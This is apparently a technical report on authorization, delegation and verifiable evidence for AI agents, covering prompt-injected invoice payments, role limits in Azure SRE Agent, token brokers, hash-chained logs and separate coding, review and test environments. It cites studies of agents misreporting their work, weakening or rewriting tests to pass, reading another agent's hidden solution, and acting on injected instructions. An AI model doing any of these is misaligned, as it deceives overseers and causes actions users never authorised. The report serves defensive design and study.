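Write U for the user's rights, A for the agent's and T for those the task needs. Suppose that in Maya's case they are:

- U = {read inbox, read invoices, send mail, pay invoices}
- A = {read inbox, read invoices, pay invoices, read contracts}
- T = {read inbox, read invoices}

The agent, acting for Maya, should have at most the rights in both of the first two sets:

U ∩ A = {read inbox, read invoices, pay invoices}

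Surapani and colleagues note that the company that runs an agent may forbid something a user asks for, and may also offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. For example, an agent may be unable to send mail for a user who can send it herself, and unable to read contracts for her although it might for a company lawyer.

The intersection still includes paying invoices, which has nothing to do with writing a summary. The task's own limit removes it:

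U ∩ A ∩ T = {read inbox, read invoices}

If the agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive one or both of these rights and nothing else. This is the subset rule from Gallo's model, applied to each delegation.

U and A come from records that a company already keeps. T is harder because somebody has to turn "summarise my invoices" into a list of operations. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this because a scope such as `files.read` does not specify which files the task concerns or when the task ends. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detail, but Surapani and colleagues found no standard that translates plain-language requests into operations. A model could draw up the list, but if injected text has already reached the model, the list may be longer than Maya intended.

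### Caller roles in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent serves whole teams and has four roles for the people who use it.

| Role | What the caller can do |
|---|---|
| Reader | Observe the agent's work, but not direct it |
| User | Chat with the agent, but not change behaviour that others share |
| Operator | Manage what the team shares, but not approve high-privilege actions |
| Administrator | Approve high-privilege actions or delegate that authority |

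Microsoft applies the caller's role before the model starts to reason. The role determines which tools the session has, what its sandbox can reach, which memory it can read and write, which credentials the system may add to its requests, and which actions need approval. Under Microsoft's rules, the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it, so the session's rights stay within U in the notation above.

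Shared memory is a difficult case for this rule. Suppose a caller with the user role tells the agent that a server is always safe to restart, and the agent saves this. Weeks later, an administrator asks the agent to deal with an outage, and it restarts the server. A check that compares rights would allow this because the administrator is allowed to restart servers, even though a user without that right helped cause the restart. Microsoft's agent relied on a memory of this kind in the shutdown described earlier.

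Checking each request cannot detect this, so Microsoft also restricts what a session can write. Someone with the user role cannot change shared behaviour, connectors to outside services or other shared settings. As a result, the agent learns less from the people who talk to it most. The roles may not fully prevent the problem, since an operator can still change things that later affect an administrator's session.

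The agent can also exceed a caller's authority when a tool can do more than its operators believe. Microsoft reports two such gaps, both now closed. An action blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel, and an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered after Microsoft had connected it. Microsoft doesn't report how often the roles have stopped anything, so the case for them rests on the design.

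The rule also works only when there is a caller. Azure SRE Agent can start an investigation from an alert with nobody in the chat. In that case there is no U to limit the agent, so its own rights have to be narrow enough by themselves.

### A read-only limit that gets lost

Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a restriction can be lost when one agent delegates to another. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a sub-agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the job is read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service has confirmed the caller's identity but has no way to detect that the request began in an email from a stranger.

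Naming both parties in the token would not have prevented this in Maya's case. She and the agent may both pay invoices, so the payment lies within U ∩ A, and only T excludes it. If the agent's token covered just the two reading rights, and the authorization server refused to issue the sub-agent anything broader, the payment would fail whether or not anyone had recognised the injected text. This depends on the sub-agent having no payment credential of its own, because it could use that instead of the narrow token.

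Where the check takes place also matters. In another example from the same paper, a calendar invitation contains a request to send salary details to an outside address. A check inside the harness can block the email because it has access to the original task and the source of the request. A check at the mail service receives only a valid token and an outside address. Unless the token also carries the limits of the task, the service must either block all mail to outsiders or let this message through. But a check at the mail service still works if a call bypasses the harness, so Surapani and colleagues recommend using both.

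They also rated three set-ups against a list of requirements, one of which was that permissions narrow at each delegation. The set-ups were MCP tools with OAuth in a single organisation, Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical workflow across two organisations. None of them met that requirement. In Bedrock, for instance, one agent can call another, but it uses the permissions of its role and does not pass on a reduced copy of what the user delegated. The ratings are their own judgements from published documentation, so a company may have added narrowing that they could not see.

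### Testing delegation with a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs and consider four attacks: using an agent's legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose, reusing a stolen token elsewhere, obtaining more rights than the task needs, and taking over a sub-agent that has too many rights.

Their baseline is a simple program they wrote themselves. It gives the main agent one broad bearer credential, passes the same credential to every sub-agent, and lets the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded against it, as one would expect when nothing outside the model checks its actions.

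The paper then examined the default settings of four widely used products. It assessed LangGraph, a framework for building agents, through tests with a script in place of the model. It assessed two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, from the code that executes tools, and MCP from its authorization specification. The three frameworks met none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing of authority, short-lived credentials and decisions made outside the model. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume that a framework includes one. MCP did better because its tokens work only with one server and expire quickly, and the server checks them itself. But the specification does not provide for narrowing authority between agents or for recording who delegated to whom.

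Dantuluri and Sundi's remedy is a broker of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. At each delegation, the broker issues a new token that is no broader than the last, expires soon, and works only for the workload identity of the agent receiving it. It checks every tool call against the token and logs the chain of delegation.

The broker stopped all four attacks and 11 attempts to defeat its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the environment's 8,100 actions, compared with all of them when it had the broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

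The figure of 8,100 is the size of the artificial environment, and 1.5 reflects the size of the generated tasks, so a ratio between them would mean little, and the paper does not rely on one. It argues that, under the broker, a hijacked sub-agent's reach depends on its task and does not grow with the company's systems. That is sound, but it follows from the design, so the 2,000 trials add little. The timing is more useful because it answers the objection that checking every call would slow an agent down: a model takes far longer to produce its next step than the broker takes to check a call.

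The claim to have stopped the misuse of legitimate authority is true only when the token is too narrow to allow that misuse. If Maya had asked the agent to pay her invoices, a fraudulent invoice could still have led it to pay the wrong supplier with a valid token.

One test also showed that the scheme is weakest when an attacker can present the victim's workload identity, because the attacker was then able to use a stolen token. The paper had stated in advance that it assumed workload identities were secure, and the scheme depends heavily on that assumption. If the downloaded script in Maya's sandbox can obtain the same identity as the agent, binding tokens to that identity does not stop the script from using them.

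None of these tests used a live model, and the authors have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks they examined. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

### What is standard and what is only proposed

Token exchange is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and SPIFFE is a stable specification from an open-source community. Neither was written for AI agents. Most agent-specific work is in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire within six months unless renewed. The IETF does not necessarily endorse them.

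Several drafts address gaps in token exchange. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard allows a list of earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking it over successive exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose to each service. Their draft expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors, including their entity types, across several kinds of token. That version expired on 1 November. Sharif's August framework is informational and does not define a protocol.

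Surapani and colleagues list the status of other documents as of 16 August 2026. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's authorization rules depend, was still a draft, although an IETF working group had adopted it and planned to submit it for approval in December. Another working group was drafting WIMSE, a set of specifications for carrying workload identity between systems. The broadest proposal for agents, AIMS, was an individual submission that no working group had adopted.

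NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents and invited comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for the Identiverse conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called the project "potential" ("SI" is the page's current term for AI). The centre has released a summary of the comments, but it is still asking whether a demonstration would be useful and has not yet drafted a project description.

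Existing standards also help only where people use them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet. More than 40 percent offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers that the team tested had at least one flaw.

A company can already use SPIFFE and token exchange to give its agents their own identities and to name the user in each request. But it has to write its own rules for narrowing the rights at each step, and a service at another company may have no way to check that the rights were narrowed.

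## What an environment can prove about the work done in it

A token can show who asked for an action and on whose behalf, but not whether the action happened or what resulted. Showing those things takes evidence, meaning a record that someone else can check of the work done in an environment. Microsoft's agent lacked such evidence when it shut down a virtual machine with its safety checks unfinished.

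### From "all tests pass" to a signed statement

After fixing a bug, an agent can tell the user that all the tests pass whether or not any test ran. The test program may leave a log file in the sandbox, but other code running there can often edit it. A harness outside the sandbox can keep its own copy of the command and output, which code inside the sandbox cannot reach. Or a separate service can fetch the code, run the tests and sign the result with a cryptographic key that never enters the sandbox. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the service's key signed the result and that nobody has changed it since.

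| Record | Who can write it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's closing message | The model | The work may not have happened |
| A log inside the sandbox | Any program there with access to the file | A program may have changed or replaced it |
| A record kept outside the sandbox | The harness or another outside component | The component may have missed an event or recorded it wrongly |
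| A signed statement | Whoever holds the signing key | The signer may have recorded something false, or the statement may concern another version of the code |

Signing a record does not make it true, since a faulty harness can sign a false log.

### How often agents misreport their own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. It counted a file as touched if one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. A separate model compared each agent's report with the list of untouched files. The report was misleading in 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs: 52.8 percent falsely claimed a full review, and 27.5 percent did not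 mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The team had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew that the files needed another look. In a further experiment with six models, instructions to use sub-agents led to more complete reviews, but not to more honest reports when a review was still incomplete.

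The team deliberately made these tasks demanding by using large collections of files in nested folders, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to everyday work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to everyday work. It sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared each with the session record. In 37.24 percent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

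The team also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Only 3.8 percent misreported which actions the agent had taken or when, while 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Checking that the agent edited the file and ran the command would therefore miss most of these errors. The sample leaves out errors that no user noticed, so the proportions among all errors may differ. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to resolve each false claim.

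Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the session record. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60 percent. Such a detector could save reviewers a lot of time, but its results are reliable only if the session record is true.

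### What PORTICO accepts as evidence

PORTICO, the monitor that issues and closes temporary grants, needs a signal that a piece of work has ended. Santos-Grueiro sorts the possible signals by source.

| Event | Source | Trust | Effect on a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasons for an action | Model text | Untrusted | None |
| A request for access, with a stated purpose | The model, in a fixed format | Advisory | Selects a rule for PORTICO to consider |
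| A test result | A process the monitor launched | Trusted | Can close it |
| The end of a subgoal or phase | The program that schedules the work, or the state of the runtime | Trusted | Can close it |
| A person's approval or withdrawal | An authenticated interface or a policy hook | Trusted | Can open or close it |
| The words "subgoal complete" | Model text | Untrusted | None |

This table lists the end of a subgoal twice, but it counts as evidence only when the report comes from outside the model. In general, the value of evidence is limited by how independent its source is of the work.

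A recorded test pass can prove less when the agent is able to edit the tests. In the timeout example, the contract lets the agent edit the test file for `src/api.py`. The agent could weaken a test until it passed, and the monitor would record a genuine pass. The record would prove that the test command succeeded, but not that the test was any good. Proving that requires tests from a location the agent cannot write to.

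A record's independence also depends on what the reader doubts. A record from a harness outside the sandbox is independent of the code inside, but bugs in the harness can still make it wrong. A customer who doubts the company that runs the agent needs a record from outside that company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator also runs the append-only log, the reader still has to trust the operator.

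### Records with only one writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had append-only logs, which the frameworks wrote themselves, and the other thirteen had no such logs. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The study's human reviewers did not check this finding.

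Careful reading does not make up for having no second record to compare against. In one study, researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, for example by reporting a failed test as passed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals.

The team then kept a ledger outside the harness, recording the traffic between the harness and the model and the processes the harness started. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own record reveals anything the record omits or invents. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers made the alterations themselves, but because the method only compares two records, it should not depend much on who made the changes.

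The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording it or the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked tool calls the model had made, for this or a similar reason. Such a record gives a false picture of the run even if every entry in it is true.

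### Was it permitted, and did it happen?

A record of an action may show whether the action was permitted or what the agent actually did. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) distinguishes the two. Authorization records from before the action can establish whether it was permitted.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented example to show how a claim can be made checkable. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, and requires an approval that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The authorization server records approvals, the mail gateway records deliveries, and the agent keeps its own log.

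| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | The server has an approval, and the gateway has a matching delivery | Met the policy |
| Second | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
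| Fourth | The gateway has a delivery from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The server's log shows whether there was permission, and the gateway's log shows what happened. The firm's settings include an approval step but show neither, because they contain no emails. The chat confirmation in the second case doesn't count under this policy, because the agent's own interface recorded it and it wasn't tied to an approval on the server.

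One email without an approval disproves the firm's statement. To support it, the firm has to show that its records include every email the statement covers and that each one had an approval. Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real deployment, and neither log can show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

### A hash chain with three entries

Many designs protect a log with a hash chain. Any change to the data changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make different data with the same hash under a sound function such as SHA-256. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, gives each entry a number, the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash:

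hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The following example uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| i | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edited `src/api.py` | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Ran tests: 2 failed | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | Deployed to production | b94d | 3fa0 |

Suppose someone later changes "2 failed" to "0 failed".

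1. A checker recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e218, which does not match the stored b94d.
2. If the forger also replaces b94d with e218, entry 3 still has b94d as its previous hash, so the link between the entries breaks.
3. If the forger corrects that too and recomputes the hash of entry 3, the chain is consistent again, but its last hash is now 5d07. Anyone who kept the original 3fa0 somewhere else can see that the log has changed.

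A person who controls the whole log can rewrite it undetected if nobody outside kept the last hash. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, therefore lets a checker supply the last hash and the number of entries from a separate source.

Tamper-evident logging does not help if an entry was false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal.

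Zhao proves that stronger cryptography cannot close this gap. Suppose emails a and b have approvals and c does not, and consider two possible histories:

- In W₁ the agent sends a and b, and its log is {a, b}.
- In W₂ the agent sends a, b and c but leaves out c, so its log is again {a, b}.

The statement that every email had an approval is true in W₁ and false in W₂. A checker who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, and the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and outside copies of the hashes don't help, because they are also the same in both histories, but the gateway's log does, because it contains c.

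### How build provenance works

Software companies had a similar problem before agents. A finished program doesn't show which source code it came from, so someone could review one version and ship another. Build provenance is a record of how a file was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for such records, and the record it recommends uses in-toto, a general format for statements about software.

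1. A build platform takes the source code at a particular commit, which is a saved version of the code, and builds the program.
2. The platform computes the program's hash and enters it as the subject of an in-toto statement.
3. In the body of the statement, the platform records the type of build, the settings, the source and other inputs, and its own identity.
4. The platform signs the statement.
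5. The recipient checks the signature against a list of trusted keys, checks that the program's hash matches the subject, confirms the type of statement, and looks up how far to trust that platform.
6. The recipient compares the source and settings with the expected ones. This can catch a build from a commit that isn't in the official repository.

SLSA's *Build* guidance has three levels of assurance. At level 1, the provenance exists but may be unsigned, and it is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs it. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from affecting one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps. This last requirement matters most for agents, because an agent that can edit the build script controls those steps. At level 2, the agent's code might be able to reach the key and sign false provenance.

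SLSA recommends relying on signed statements rather than inferring things from a platform's settings, which are very hard to get right and keep right. Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, had internet access that the prompt's author did not know about. But the recipient of a signed statement still has to trust the platform that signs it. Provenance also shows only where a program came from, so it can be perfect even when an agent wrote bad code.

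### A draft format for agent action records

Mih's draft proposes a similar record for a single action by an agent. The draft builds on SCITT, an IETF framework in which an independent service keeps an append-only log of signed statements. If Maya's agent pays an invoice, the process is roughly as follows.

1. A gate, the component that allows or refuses actions, reaches a verdict. The record gives the agent's version, the organisation it acts for, the time, and whether a person, a policy or the other party to the transaction made the decision. It may credit a person only if one actually acted.
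2. The record gives the state of the payment. "Dispatched" means that the request went out but nobody has observed the result. "Confirmed" requires a hash of the response that came back. Other values cover payments that were only planned, that failed, or that somebody later reversed.
3. The record also shows who vouches for the payment. The value is `gate_executed` if the payment went through the gate, and `runtime_claimed` if the gate only gave its verdict and the program that made the payment reported success.
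4. A hash of the record becomes its identifier. The producer can sign the identifier and register it with the outside service.

A reader can give less weight to a record with the value `runtime_claimed`, so the rule about independence is built into the format. The draft also requires a record for every refusal, because a reader cannot tell from a log of successes alone whether the gate ever stopped anything.

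A confirmed payment may still not have arrived. The hash proves only that the producer received a certain response, which could have been forged. A valid signature does not prove that the signer was authorized to speak for the company. A producer can also omit a verdict it was required to record without leaving a trace, as with the missing email in Zhao's proof.

The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 1 March 2027. It is changing quickly. The July version put the whole record inside the signed statement, but the August version signs only the identifier, which it computes differently.

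Other rules leave similar gaps. AIMS, the broad proposal for agent identity, had become a working-group draft by September. It requires tamper-evident records, but Zhao points out that its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

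### When a genuine record is poor evidence

A complete log can itself expose secrets. Microsoft's agent copied a customer's credential into its findings and its memory, and a full log of the run would have contained another copy, as would a ledger of everything that passes between harness and model. If the log is hash-chained, removing the secret breaks the chain.

Mih's draft deals with this by keeping credentials and users' identities out of the record, even as hashes. A hash does not hide a short account number, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Tool inputs and outputs appear only as hashes, which an investigator can use to check a surviving copy of a file but not to recover the file. *aiAuthZ* instead encrypts the contents, stores them, and erases them after a set period. Its chain covers hashes of the contents, not the encrypted copies, so it can still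 be verified after the erasure. But anyone who could read the log before then may have copied the secret.

A proof file can also exist without proving anything. A team might require a test report before accepting a change but check only that the file is there, so a report of failed tests would be accepted. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left one line, which gave the number of files and noted that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same line when it has found problems, so the output, though real, did not show whether the code had passed. Something other than the agent has to read the full result, including the exit code, which signals whether the program succeeded or failed. Signatures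 also protect only those who check them, so SLSA makes this check the recipient's job from level 2 onwards.

Even a true, independent record can be about the wrong version of the code. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was genuine, but it listed an older commit, and the new version had not started. A test report has the same problem if the agent edits the code after the tests have run. To catch this, whatever runs the tests should put the commit's hash in its report, and whoever relies on the report should compare that hash with the hash of the commit they are about to accept. If the two differ, the tests have to run again.

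## Coding, review and verification as separate environments

Comparing hashes protects a project only if the agent that wrote the code cannot skip the comparison or change the records it relies on. One way to ensure this is to write, review and test the code in separate environments, none of which can deploy it.

### One change in three environments

Suppose that, in the timeout task from earlier, the specification requires a request with no timeout to wait as long as it takes, and one with a timeout of zero to give up at once. The table shows one way to divide the work.

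| | Coding | Review | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read | The specification and the source code | The specification, the source code and the proposed change | The specification and the names and arguments of the functions to test |
| May write | Its own copy of the code | Comments | Tests, before the code arrives |
| May run | The program and the coder's own tests | The program, in a throwaway copy | The new tests, on the proposed commit |
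| May contact | Approved package servers | Nothing outside | Nothing outside |
| Identity | The coding agent, for the user who asked | The review agent, for the project | The test service, for the project |
| Evidence to hand on | A commit and its hash | Findings, with the hash of the commit they concern | Full test output, exit code and commit hash, with a signature from outside the sandbox |
| Credentials | Read access to the project, write access to one proposal branch | Read access, and permission to comment on this change | Read access to this commit, and a signing key |

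A component outside each sandbox can hold these credentials and use them on the agent's behalf.

The coding agent writes a line of Python that uses `if timeout:` to decide whether to apply the timeout. Python treats zero as false, so a request with a timeout of zero now waits indefinitely. The agent's tests cover a five-second timeout and no timeout, and both pass. The agent then passes on a commit whose hash begins with 4f2a.

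The review agent compares the change with the specification but overlooks the line. In the verification environment, another agent has already written tests from the specification, and the one that sets the timeout to zero fails. The coding agent receives the test's input, the expected result and the actual result, and corrects the line. The correction creates a new commit, 91bd, so the review and the tests have to run again.

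Merging, the fourth step, adds the change to the main branch, the shared version from which a project builds its releases. Only a job separate from the three environments can write to that branch, and this job can be a short program with no model in it. It checks that the review and the signed test report both concern 91bd, that the tests passed, and that everyone whose approval the project requires has given it. It also has to check whether the main branch has changed since the tests ran, because if it has, the merged version will not have been tested.

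Separate folders are not enough to keep environments apart. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked in separate folders but shared a version history. One agent used the history to read another's unfinished solution, which nobody had explicitly forbidden. The researchers then gave each run a fresh copy of the code with a single commit and no shared history.

### The argument for separation

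Three premises support this arrangement:

1. A reviewer that can edit the work is not independent of it.
2. A writer that controls the tests can shape their result.
3. An environment that reads outside contributions should not also hold the right to publish.

### A reviewer with write access

If a review agent corrects a faulty line itself, nobody else has reviewed the new version. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that a verifier should demonstrate defects but never fix them, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder.

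Some models also accept more faulty code when they wrote it themselves. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models judge code by the same ten models, without telling them which model wrote it. Three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own faulty implementations, but only 37 to 52 percent of the other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own and 75 percent of the others'. The remaining models accepted nearly everything, so there was little room for a difference between their own code and the others'. The study did not include reviewers that had edited someone else's code, so its support for the premise is indirect.

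The main objection is that removing write access does not eliminate the mistakes a writer and a reviewer share. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, requires a fully independent verifier to be separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions yet use the same model and have the same blind spots. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which one instance of a model handed work to another. Both instances failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but changing only the vendor did not.

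A reviewer without write access cannot alter the work it is judging, whatever model it runs on. Its ability to notice mistakes probably depends more on having something the writer lacked, such as different training or a test result, than on lacking write access.

OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) takes the restriction further with an example validator that has no tools and judges possible security flaws from selected source files. Ordinary code checks that each finding refers to a real place in those files, and any fix is a separate step that a person reviews first. In one run, a finding about login tokens stayed open because the service that verified them was outside the selected files. By default, the validator uses the same model as the specialists whose work it checks, so it could easily make the same mistakes even though its role and context are independent.

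### Who controls the tests

Agents sometimes change a test to fit an incorrect program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect engineering code. In 30 of them, the agent changed a test, or how it interpreted the result, instead of correcting the program. Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected value for the stress in a material with a calculation that matched its wrong output. In 71 runs, the program and its tests shared a mistaken or unchecked assumption. Language models classified the runs, so some of these counts may be off.

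Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, warns of failures such as tests that pass whatever the program does, or an agent that deletes the tests. In Miranda's workflow, three different agents review each change, and the agent that wrote the change makes the corrections.

Writing the tests in a separate environment creates extra work. The test writer has to know the names and arguments of functions that may not exist yet, and it can misread the specification. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from specifications alone and ran them on the human developers' correct code. The code passed only 30 to 56 percent of the test suites, depending on the model. Each false failure sends the coding agent to repair working code, unless another role is added to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, which requires more model calls.

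Sion and April found that false failures were rare in the three services they tested. The frequency of false failures varies a lot and probably depends on how much the specification leaves open.

### Reading outside contributions

On many public projects, anyone can open a pull request (a proposal to merge a change), and a review agent has to read whatever it contains. If the agent's environment could also merge or release code, an instruction hidden in a code comment might lead it to publish a stranger's change, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. GitHub already limits this risk in ordinary automation by giving jobs read-only permissions by default when they run on a pull request from a fork (a separate copy of the project).

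Three separate environments may be more trouble than they are worth for a small private task, such as correcting one word in a file that no outsider can edit. In a pilot by Sion and April, the agent solved 19 of 20 short programming tasks, which left too few faults to compare verification methods.

A project does not have to adopt every separation at once. Someone working alone could do without a separate reviewer and tester and still leave merging to another job. This takes little effort and is useful because even a private coding agent reads web pages and other people's packages, which may be unsafe.

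### Crabbox's writer, tester and arbiter

Crabbox is a tool that copies a project to a clean remote machine, runs a command there and brings back chosen files. Crabbox's *Hermetic Agent Evidence* describes a way to use it with three roles.

| Role | May read | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Code writer | The specification and a guide for this role | Must not read the tests |
| Test writer | The specification and a guide for this role | Must not read the code |
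| Arbiter | The specification, the work of both writers and a hidden source of correct answers | May assign blame, but may not pass either writer material it must not read |

When the code and a test disagree, the arbiter decides which one departs from the specification. A project can check this step with a deliberately wrong test. In Crabbox's example, the code follows the specification, but the test expects the wrong result for case folding, which lets a program treat capital and small letters alike. A pipeline that assumed every test was correct would send the code back for repair, but the arbiter should attribute the error to the test writer.

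The run produces a proof file that records what each role could read, the results of checks for leaks between roles, hashes of the files the roles produced, and the verdict. Crabbox can withhold a success report if the proof file is missing.

According to the documentation, the project's harness keeps the roles apart, and Crabbox doesn't enforce the separation. All the files are in one copy of the project, so a writer with an ordinary shell could probably open the other writer's work, and the project would then depend on its leak checks. Crabbox checks that the proof file exists but doesn't check its contents. Crabbox is also not meant to contain hostile code from several customers. Users are told to wait for a reviewed way to supply credentials before running the pattern with live models that need them, which suggests that the demonstration uses prepared outputs. The demonstration's one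 planted disagreement is weak evidence of how well a model would settle a real one.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a stricter separation for building test problems. One agent writes the tests and another writes the reference solution, and access permissions prevent each from seeing the other's code or results. An adjudicator works from the specification and from summaries of both sides. People remain responsible for deciding whether the tests are fair.

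### Tests written without seeing the code

The best experimental support for separation concerns tests written by an agent that has not seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for three sets of programming tasks, and excluded those with obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation, after the faulty program, or in a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

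Tests that models wrote in a new conversation detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with 14 percent for tests written after the code. The gap appeared in all five models, and neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained it. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not close the gap. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3, were small or old by current standards.

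Sion and April preregistered their study and planted 46 faults in three services that keep track of earlier requests. The agent that built the software had made no errors, but its tests missed planted faults that involved subtle interactions. A verifier in a fresh context detected significantly more of them (p = 0.006). Using another provider's model as the verifier brought no further gain.

Even a deliberate second check can fail if the checker has seen the first attempt. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw a defective calculation from a satellite catalogue and were asked to write a second one to check it. Of the 30 programs they wrote, 22 gave the same wrong count, though new names and comments made them look like separate work. Neither explicitly asking for independence nor banning shared code helped.

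Hamdi and colleagues gave a tester control over submission as well. The tester could run the compiled versions that the coder published but could not read their source code. It wrote its tests from the specification, kept them across versions, and sent back comments with the names of failed tests. Only the tester could approve the final version. In one run, the first version agreed almost exactly with a known solution but failed when the tester tried other loads and shapes. The tester's feedback exposed two separate errors, and the third version passed.

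With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8 percent. When each model worked alone and had to answer in a single reply without running code, Astra scored 68.8 percent and Fable 79.4 percent. Part of the gain probably comes from running the code, since another model, Claude Opus 5, went from 65.9 to 77.1 percent when it could run and revise its programs without a separate tester. The study covered only 17 tasks and did not give the arrangements equal computing budgets, and Hamdi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

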